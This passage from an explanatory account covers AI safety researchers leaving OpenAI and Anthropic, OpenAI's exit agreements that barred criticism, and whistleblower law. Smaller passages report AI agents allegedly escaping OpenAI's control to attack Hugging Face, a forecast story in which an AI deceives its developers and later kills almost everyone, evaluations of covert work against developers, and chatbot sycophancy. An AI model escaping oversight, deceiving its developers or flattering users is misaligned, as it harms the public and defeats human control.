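Altman replied to Leike on the day of the thread, writing that he was sorry to see him go and that "he's right we have a lot more to do". On Saturday Brockman posted a longer reply signed by both men, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, to address the questions that Leike's departure had raised. They wrote that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before this was popular, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and had adopted a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, the year before. They said they did not yet know when new models would meet their standard for release, and that they would accept delays if it took longer.

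Altman and Brockman did not discuss the team's compute or Leike's long disagreement with them, but their letter did show part of what the disagreement was about. They thought safety came from close feedback, rigorous testing and experience with real systems, so releasing products was one way for a company to learn to make them safe. Leike's team had started from the premise that methods that work on today's models will fail on much smarter ones. If that is right, experience with products can mislead, because the tests go well until the models become too capable for people to check. The two sides could therefore agree that safety mattered a great deal and still divide the company's chips quite differently.

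Leike's thread clearly caused the reply, but it did not cause the end of his team. On the day he posted, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, and the company reassigned the 25 or so people who remained. OpenAI had already chosen John Schulman, a co-founder who had supported Altman in November, to take over Leike's duties, according to a Verge report carried by Techyes. OpenAI probably dissolved the team because it had lost both leaders, and it might well have done so even if Leike had left as quietly as Sutskever.

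OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee, headed by Altman, at the end of May. Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as Superalignment, which is misleading because the committee made recommendations about safety decisions across OpenAI's projects, while Superalignment had done research. The timing suggests a response to the criticism, but OpenAI had recently begun training its next frontier model and would have had reason to set up a review anyway. Altman gave up his place that September, when OpenAI turned the committee into an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. The change answered an obvious complaint that a chief executive was supervising himself, though Leike had not publicly asked for it.

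The 20% promise outlasted the Superalignment team. In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman and asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour it. He wrote on X soon afterwards that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. The original promise was for Superalignment, which OpenAI had announced as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Altman's version counted that existing work too, so it was easier to fulfil. Still, the senators could press him only because OpenAI had published a number, and they knew to ask because insiders had said that the company was not meeting it. Leike's more general criticism about shiny products led to no comparable question.

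The criticism's effect inside the company is much harder to judge. Axios wrote that the departures might point to a wider division among the staff, but were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over Altman's strategy of speed. Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. If he was being candid, either the team's treatment had improved after May or it had never looked as bad to him as it did to Leike.

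### Moving to a competitor

By the end of May, Leike had joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. There he began working on how to supervise systems that people cannot easily judge, how a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor, and how to automate alignment research. This research largely continued the Superalignment programme he had worked on at OpenAI.

Leike's move to a competitor gave people a reason to doubt his protest. Within two weeks of criticising OpenAI, he joined Anthropic, which benefits when customers or recruits lose faith in OpenAI. He may have been looking for a better position all along. The move also poses a problem for anyone who shares his fears, because Anthropic builds frontier models too, and a gifted researcher who helps it keep up adds to the pressure on other companies. Earlier attempts to create a safer company had also given the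 existing ones another rival. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy home for AGI than Google, and Anthropic's founders later made a similar judgement about OpenAI.

The first doubt is weaker than it looks. Kahn's sources confirmed the complaint about compute, and its truth doesn't depend on where Leike works. He also moved to a company that offered him the same research, as one would expect if he meant what he said.

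The second is a real drawback, and the best reply is that Leike's kind of research, unlike Brundage's policy work, needs access to the most capable models. If Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, Leike's move shifted talent to the more careful company. It may also have hurt OpenAI more than a move to a university would have, because companies notice when competitors hire their best people. OpenAI doesn't necessarily lose the results of his research either. Its 2023 announcement had described work on the safety of other companies' models as an important part of the team's job, and a competitor can likewise publish work that helps OpenAI.

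This depends on whether Anthropic is the safer company and whether it will remain so under commercial pressure. Leike had to judge that from outside the company, and he had earlier been impressed by OpenAI's promise of compute while working there. He could still criticise OpenAI after the move, but as an employee of its closest competitor he would have had trouble persuading anyone that he was disinterested.

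Sutskever instead founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders promised to sell nothing before they had built a safe superintelligence, so that product cycles and short-term commercial pressure would not distract them. This sounds much like Leike's complaint about shiny products, but Sutskever never accused OpenAI of giving in to such pressures. His company also intended to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and investors valued it at about $32 billion within a year. People who think the main danger is a race to build advanced AI will see the company as another competitor in it.

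### OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI kept creating and disbanding safety teams. In September 2024, Altman announced a mission alignment team to promote the company's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The next month, OpenAI ended the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. It disbanded the mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

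Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, whom the company had made vice president of research and safety. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

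The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and had divided the work between senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the report, then added a denial from a company spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its account. Both sides seem to agree that specialists in separate areas now do the work, but they disagree about whether those specialists are still a team.

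There is a reasonable case for such arrangements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* explains that a separate safety team often sees a model only after developers have made the important choices, while a safety researcher who sits among the developers can object earlier. But the same managers then answer for both speed and caution, and nobody has the job of opposing them. Superalignment's history complicates both arguments, because formal independence does little for a team unless someone powerful is prepared to defend it. Superalignment was a separate team with a famous leader and a publicly announced budget, and its managers could still refuse it chips.

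In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He blamed an internal culture that put "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety and accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is close to what Leike had written two and a half years earlier. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. These alleged failures involve monitoring and security, which were both on Leike's list.

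No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If other careful companies face the same problem, the attack is weaker evidence about OpenAI's culture in particular. But a company that missed warning signs in its own test environment had evidently not spent enough on monitoring, whatever its rivals were doing. Leike had publicly pointed out that weakness in 2024.

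The outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 will examine some of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Apollo Research, another evaluator, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presented these assessments as support for commitments it had made in a White House accord. There is no sign that Leike's 2024 criticism influenced OpenAI's decision to admit the assessors.

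## Kokotajlo and the agreements that barred criticism of OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a less senior researcher than Leike, left in April and declined to sign. His refusal helped make the terms public, and OpenAI dropped most of them within a week of the first press report.

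Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and forecast the progress of AI there. In a New York Times report, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Like Leike, he raised his concerns inside the company before he left. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. When he resigned, he wrote to his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

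### What leavers had to sign

Kelsey Piper explained how the terms worked in two articles for the news site Vox. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed them on 17 May, and her follow-up five days later drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

The terms were powerful because employees' equity was at stake. OpenAI paid many employees more in units, which entitled them to a share of its profits, than in salary. Employees at technology companies generally assume that the company cannot take back units once they have vested. But the founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity required departing employees to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. Few employees seem to have noticed this condition when they joined.

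A general release is usually a routine waiver of legal claims against a former employer. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and a secrecy clause covering the agreement itself, so even admitting to having signed it was a breach. In exchange, they kept the equity units they had already earned. Companies that want such a promise more often offer extra severance pay, which employees can turn down without losing anything they own. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

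OpenAI also gave people little time to decide, and most signed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the agreements expired after seven days, although the company's founding documents allowed 60. One departing employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

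After one former employee declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it might cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash. He would still own the units but might never be able to sell them. The founding documents gave the company complete discretion over who could join these sales and let it reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

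The agreements thus made criticizing OpenAI after leaving most expensive for the people who probably had the most to say. Someone who had spent a few months at the company could refuse to sign and lose little money, while someone who had spent years there, and had seen more of how it made decisions, usually had far more equity at risk. Hirschman had worried that the best critics leave first, and the agreements gave OpenAI a way to keep them quiet after they left.

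The secrecy clause also harmed people who had not signed. Because signatories could not disclose that they had signed, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them. Even sincere praise for OpenAI from a former employee became hard to interpret.

### What Kokotajlo expected to lose

Kokotajlo's sacrifice became public through a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. A user called simeon_c suggested that donors reward him for refusing to sign, and Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He had wanted to be able to criticise the company later. He added that he did not yet know what he would want to say and that the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

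Press reports broadly agree with Kokotajlo's account. According to the NZ Herald, he valued the equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* gives about $2 million. The higher figure may reflect a different valuation of the units, or it may be the family's total wealth mistaken for the stake, since $1.7 million is 85% of $2 million.

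According to Wikipedia, Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his vested equity. But he did not know he would keep it when he refused to sign, and he had prepared to give up all of it, which made it hard to accuse him of speaking out for gain.

One forum user asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another thought that anyone who had promised not to criticise a major AI company should not hold a leading position in AI safety, least of all in policy, and that Kokotajlo's future work was worth more than his equity. The second argument is stronger because the $1.7 million could be donated only once, while the agreement had no end date and a policy researcher who signed it would have to consider it every time she wrote about the company.

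Although Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI, which prevented him from revealing what he had learned at work. A non-disparagement agreement goes further in one respect, because it bars criticism even when it is based on public information. One forum user thought that broad confidentiality agreements were nearly as bad, because people unsure of what they may say tend to say nothing. Another pointed out that such agreements are routine, and that he had signed one with OpenAI just to attend an event. Both agreed that secret promises not to criticise were worse.

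### OpenAI releases its former staff

The day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He accepted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, said he had not known about the provision, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" as chief executive. He also wrote that the company had been correcting the paperwork for about a month and that any worried former employee could contact him, which meant asking a favour of someone they might want to criticise.

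The second article made the apology look incomplete. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Vox published a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that stated the 60-day rule, and founding documents that Altman had signed in April 2023. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman knew about the clauses. Chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so his signatures are better evidence that he was responsible than that he knew. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

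On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also said it would stop enforcing the non-disparagement clauses and drop them from its standard paperwork. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not say how many people the exception covered. People who had negotiated their own departure terms, perhaps because they were senior, seem most likely to have had a mutual clause.

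Some outsiders suspected that OpenAI had quietly left out well-known safety researchers, who would be unable to complain if it had. Piper replied that she was confident the company had withdrawn the clause widely, and that most people who received the message had not announced it. Vox also pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let all former employees sell units regardless of what they had signed or said. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

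The evidence that outside criticism changed OpenAI's policy is stronger here than in the cases of Leike or Brundage. Departing employees had objected to particular terms, and OpenAI dropped those terms six days after an article about them. Kwon may be right that his team had already found the problem, but the leaked emails show the company was still pressing people to sign that spring. Kokotajlo does not deserve all the credit, since other former employees leaked the documents, Piper published them, and Vox's sources described a firestorm among the staff.

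Current employees had good reason to be angry, since anyone who held equity could expect to face the same choice one day. Few of them would have gained personally from more computing power for Superalignment. The concession was also easy to make because OpenAI only had to rewrite a contract, while the pivot to safety that Kokotajlo had asked for in 2023 would have meant slowing its main business.

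### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter to all advanced AI companies. The signatories argued that the companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and dangers that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They wrote that until governments supervise the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements, they added, allow employees to raise concerns only with the companies that may be at fault.

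Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of the former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The four current employees signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. The other two signatories came from Google DeepMind. Ramana Kumar had left the company, and Neel Nanda signed by name while still working there. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

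The signatories asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with equity they had earned. They also wanted an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. Finally, they asked companies to support open criticism by letting staff speak to any of those bodies or to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

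The remaining demand was the most controversial because it involved confidential information. The signatories wanted companies not to retaliate against someone who publishes such information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one exists, and should never release more than necessary. Where there is no such process, they thought employees should be free to go to the public. A company could reasonably object that this lets each employee decide when a process is inadequate, and that a mistaken leak might help a competitor or a hostile government. The signatories replied that companies could remove the problem by building a process that people trust.

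OpenAI had already removed its own non-disparagement clauses, which partly met the demand to allow criticism. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company valued rigorous debate and had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline does not meet the demand for a route to regulators or an independent body. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the signatories without charge. He pointed out that whistleblower law traditionally protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers in the letter involved nothing illegal.

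### Whether the signatories had anything to reveal

Critics noticed how little the signatories disclosed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) told readers who hoped for shocking allegations that they would probably be disappointed. By its count, Kokotajlo had made a single specific complaint to the New York Times. He said that in 2022, without approval from a safety board the two companies ran jointly, Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. The New York Times later reported that Microsoft had revised its answer and acknowledged small tests with an early version of GPT-4, so the complaint was better founded than it first appeared.

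Platformer also reported the signatories' explanation that the agreements they had signed as a condition of working at OpenAI prevented them from saying more. This explanation is fair, but only up to a point. Two weeks before the letter, OpenAI had released most former employees from the ban on criticism, but not from their duty of confidentiality. They could now call the company reckless, but might face legal action if they published the documents that would prove it. The letter's demand about confidential information was meant to solve this problem.

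Platformer complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their general worries to their companies' products or explain what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality does not fully explain these omissions, since a former employee can describe good practice without giving away secrets. The letter's signatories might answer that they were asking for a right to speak and did not need to agree on what to say, and that a longer list of criticisms would have lost signatures. Several of them later became more specific, and Saunders is the clearest example.

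### The regulator and the Senate

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, representatives of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked Gary Gensler, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to investigate OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. The SEC also pays rewards to some whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office released the letter, said OpenAI's policies seemed to deter staff from speaking up and from receiving the compensation due to them.

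Unlike the open letter, the complaint relied on rules against obstructing reports to the SEC, so the whistleblowers did not have to show that OpenAI's models posed any risk. But these rules protect only reports to the regulator, and employers can still restrict what staff tell the press. There is no public sign that the SEC acted on the complaint.

Senator Grassley (2024) followed up by asking OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements, and requested copies of the new versions by 15 August. His request to see the text made it harder for OpenAI to reply with a general assurance, as a company can to a newspaper.

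Saunders testified in September at a Senate hearing on what insiders could reveal about AI. The other witnesses listed in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) included Helen Toner, who had voted with Sutskever to dismiss Altman, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's AI ethics team. *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Luskin, 2024) reports that the committee wanted to learn how and why the government should regulate the industry.

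Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. His most striking claim to the senators, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), was that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say when this was or how the weakness worked, but the claim is much more precise than a complaint about safety culture, and a regulator with access to OpenAI's records could check it.

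Saunders was also worried about testing. OpenAI had just announced o1, a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He credited OpenAI with pioneering tests for such abilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss something dangerous in a later system. He thought AGI might be possible in as little as three years. He backed the complaint that Superalignment had been short of resources.

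Saunders made requests that a legislature could act on. He asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear point of contact for them in government, outside testing before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body of the kind that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. He attached the Right to Warn letter as an appendix.

### What the law protects in late 2026

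In 2024, American law gave people like Kokotajlo little help. California already prevented employers from using separation agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. Someone who thought OpenAI's research was lawful but reckless could not rely on that rule. Legislators in California, Brussels and Washington have since tried to fill the gap.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It forbids companies that train frontier models to punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model escapes its developer's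 control. Employees do not have to show that the company broke any law, so SB 53 addresses the signatories' main objection to older whistleblower rules.

SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law does not mention people who have already left. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to investigate, but not statements to the press or the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update anyone who uses it on the investigation. The law would probably have done little for Kokotajlo, since he worked on forecasts and made his criticisms in public after he resigned.

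The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive expressly protects people who report what they learned in a job they have since left, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also lets people go public if official reports lead nowhere or if the public is in imminent danger, and employers cannot make staff sign these rights away. The directive covers reports of breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the law's purpose, but not warnings about a danger that is entirely lawful.

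The difference matters less because the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that knowingly ignored a serious danger could well be in breach. The directive may not help a researcher who lives in San Francisco and has a Californian contract, because each member state applies it through its own national law.

Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu proposed a matching bill in the House. It would protect current and former employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Employers could not use contracts to take these protections away. Like SB 53, the bill is designed for reports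 to officials and to people within the company, so it might not protect a former employee who posted her concerns online. It does not appear to have become law by late 2026.

None of these measures clearly protects a researcher in California who resigns and then uses confidential information to warn the public about a danger that breaks no law. The signatories had asked for that freedom if companies did not provide an adequate process.

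### Exit terms at other companies

Information about other companies' terms is patchy, partly because of secrecy clauses. In mid-2024, a LessWrong user claimed that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that some severance agreements had included such terms. He said that the company had begun removing them, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that it would not enforce the promise against anyone who raised safety concerns. Leavers who refused to sign would lose only their severance, and there is no evidence that Anthropic threatened vested equity as OpenAI had. Those who signed still could not criticise the company.

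Google DeepMind's best-known exit terms are noncompete agreements, which Business Insider reported in 2025 kept some of its British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year. These agreements do not forbid criticism, but they do discourage moves like Leike's. Little is public about what departing employees sign at Meta or xAI. OpenAI's promised change applies to its standard paperwork, so a departing executive could presumably still agree to stay silent in a negotiated settlement.

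### Kokotajlo's work since leaving

Kokotajlo kept criticising OpenAI. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that resignations had badly reduced the number of AGI safety researchers there, and the magazine's list of departures included Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. In April 2025 he joined the same court brief as Adler. Under the agreement he had refused, either action could have cost him his equity.

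His best-known work, *AI 2027*, concerns the industry as a whole. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit he leads that forecasts AI development, published it in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a detailed month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems that are good at programming and uses them to speed up its own research. Each generation helps to build a better one, until the researchers can no longer follow the work or be sure what the systems are trying to do.

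In the story, the staff then find evidence that their most advanced system has deceived them. An insider leaks this to the New York Times, and the government steps in. AI 2027 then has two endings. In one, the company keeps going because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power. AI 2027 describes the story as a forecast of what might happen and recommends neither ending.

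The forecast attracted many more readers than Kokotajlo's earlier statements, and many critics. One of the most thorough, a physicist who writes as titotal, argued that part of the forecast's mathematical model would produce early dates almost regardless of the data. The authors accepted some corrections. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story and gave "around 2030" as his rough estimate for AGI. His group has continued to revise its figures since. Published dates make a forecaster's errors easy to show, which may be why critics examined his reasoning more closely than Platformer had been able to examine the letter.

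It is hard to say how much *AI 2027* owed to his resignation. None of his co-authors was a former OpenAI employee, and the argument rests on public evidence, as his confidentiality terms required. But reporters routinely introduced him as the man who had risked his equity to criticise OpenAI. An OpenAI employee would have needed the company's approval to publish a story in which a thinly disguised version of it loses control of its AI. Someone who had signed the exit agreement might have worried that the story counted as disparagement.

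In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going. OpenBrain's leaders give a very similar reason for carrying on in the story's ending where nearly everyone dies.

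## Sharma and Hitzig in February 2026: a general warning and a specific objection

Two researchers left AI companies on Monday 9 February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted a farewell letter warning that the world was in peril, but he didn't name any decision he objected to. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days later she explained in the New York Times what she thought was wrong with the plan and what the company could do instead. Both had worked at their companies for about two years and drew wide coverage within days, so their statements differed most clearly in how specific they were.

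### Sharma's letter

Sharma had joined Anthropic after a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, and had led his team since it began in early 2025. In the letter, which he later reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, and had built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He had also written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

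Most of the two-page letter is warm. Sharma thanked his colleagues for their kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions, and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted to. The warning takes up one paragraph. "The world is in peril", he wrote, from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He hoped to take a poetry degree and devote himself to "courageous speech". The letter ends with four footnotes and a poem by William Stafford.

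Sharma did not say what the pressures were, who applied them or what Anthropic had set aside as a result. A footnote partly explains why. He had written about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. He had therefore raised his concerns inside the company before he left, and colleagues who had read the documents probably knew what he meant.

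Sharma had published something much more specific while he was still an employee. In January, he and his co-authors released a study of whether chatbots weaken people's control over their own lives, based on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* (2026) describes the study, and Hawley (2026) lists some of its findings in *A 'World in Peril'*. In some conversations, Claude encouraged users who believed that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. A company can retrain a model to stop doing such things, and Sharma did not have to resign to point them out. His resignation may well have brought the study more readers, though, since reports of his departure described it.

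### How readers and Anthropic responded

The letter passed a million views within hours, according to Mugglehead, and many who wrote about it mocked it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* wondered whether Sharma should have let ChatGPT write it. It also quoted X user Michal Podlewski, who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". Gizmodo asked whether Sharma would now reveal what he had seen inside the industry, quoted his plan to study poetry and wished him luck. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* made the same complaint more seriously, arguing that if AI is as dangerous as these researchers think, someone has to slow it down, and that people who hint at their fears on X and then disappear probably won't.

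The philosopher and psychiatrist McGilchrist praised both Sharma and Hitzig in *AI and me and a hero called Mrinank* and hoped that many other AI workers would follow them. He already knew something of Sharma's concerns, because Sharma had sent him the study of Claude's users a day before he saw the letter.

Other readers supplied the details that Sharma had left out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* introduced the letter with a list of Anthropic's compromises, such as taking money from authoritarian regimes and working with the US Department of Defense. Sharma had mentioned none of them. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported that "the safety team" faced constant pressure, whereas Sharma had written about the organisation as a whole. This small change turns a remark about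 a company's difficulties into an accusation that managers were pressuring their safety staff.

Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. The correction was fair, since several headlines had overstated his role. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reports that Ethan Perez, a safety leader at the company, told the Telegraph that Sharma's work had been "critical" to making Anthropic and other AI companies safer. Neither reply addressed the pressures Sharma had written about.

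A few days later, Sharma wrote that he had not expected so many people to read the letter, had only wished to say goodbye honestly, and would now be silent for a time. He does not appear to have since named the decisions he had in mind. Given his purpose, it would be unfair to treat the letter as a failed exposé. But he posted it publicly, and when someone in his position writes that the world is in peril, strangers can reasonably ask what he knows.

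### Hitzig's essay

Hitzig had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models and worked on its early safety policies. In her essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that advertising was not immoral. AI is expensive to run, and advertisements can pay for access for people who could never afford the $200 a month that the best subscriptions cost.

Hitzig objected to advertising based on what people had told ChatGPT. For years they had confided in it about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She called the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She feared that advertisers' money would lead OpenAI to use the archive to manipulate people in ways that nobody yet understood or could prevent.

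OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements, place them below ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business that would reward it for breaking them. She gave the example of Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but later abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig thought OpenAI might already be moving in the same direction. It had reportedly been trying to increase the number of people who used ChatGPT each day, probably by making the model more flattering, a fault that Sharma had studied at Anthropic.

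Hitzig uses the comparison with Facebook to warn about incentives, but it cannot show that OpenAI will do the same. She relied on press reports for her claim about daily users and disclosed nothing confidential. Her essay is weaker as testimony because any outsider could have made much of the argument. But it also shows that a former employee can make a precise objection without breaking a confidentiality agreement, at least when the decision she objects to is public. Sharma was complaining about how a company behaved internally, which is much harder to describe without revealing confidential information.

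Hitzig proposed three ways to keep AI widely available without exploiting its users. OpenAI could charge businesses extra when they use AI to do work that people used to be paid for, and spend the money on free access for everyone else. It could keep the advertising but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over which conversations OpenAI could use. Or it could hand control of the data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users. She gave the example of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether to share their health records with researchers.

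Some of these proposals are easier to adopt than others. Hitzig compared the surcharge to the fund that American telephone companies must pay into to make service affordable for rural and poor households. Regulators impose that duty on the whole industry, whereas an AI company that charged extra on its own would probably lose business to its competitors. OpenAI could have created an independent board without a law requiring it, as Meta did with the Oversight Board that rules on what Facebook may remove. Hitzig admitted that critics have questioned how well Meta's board works.

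### The advertising test and OpenAI's answer

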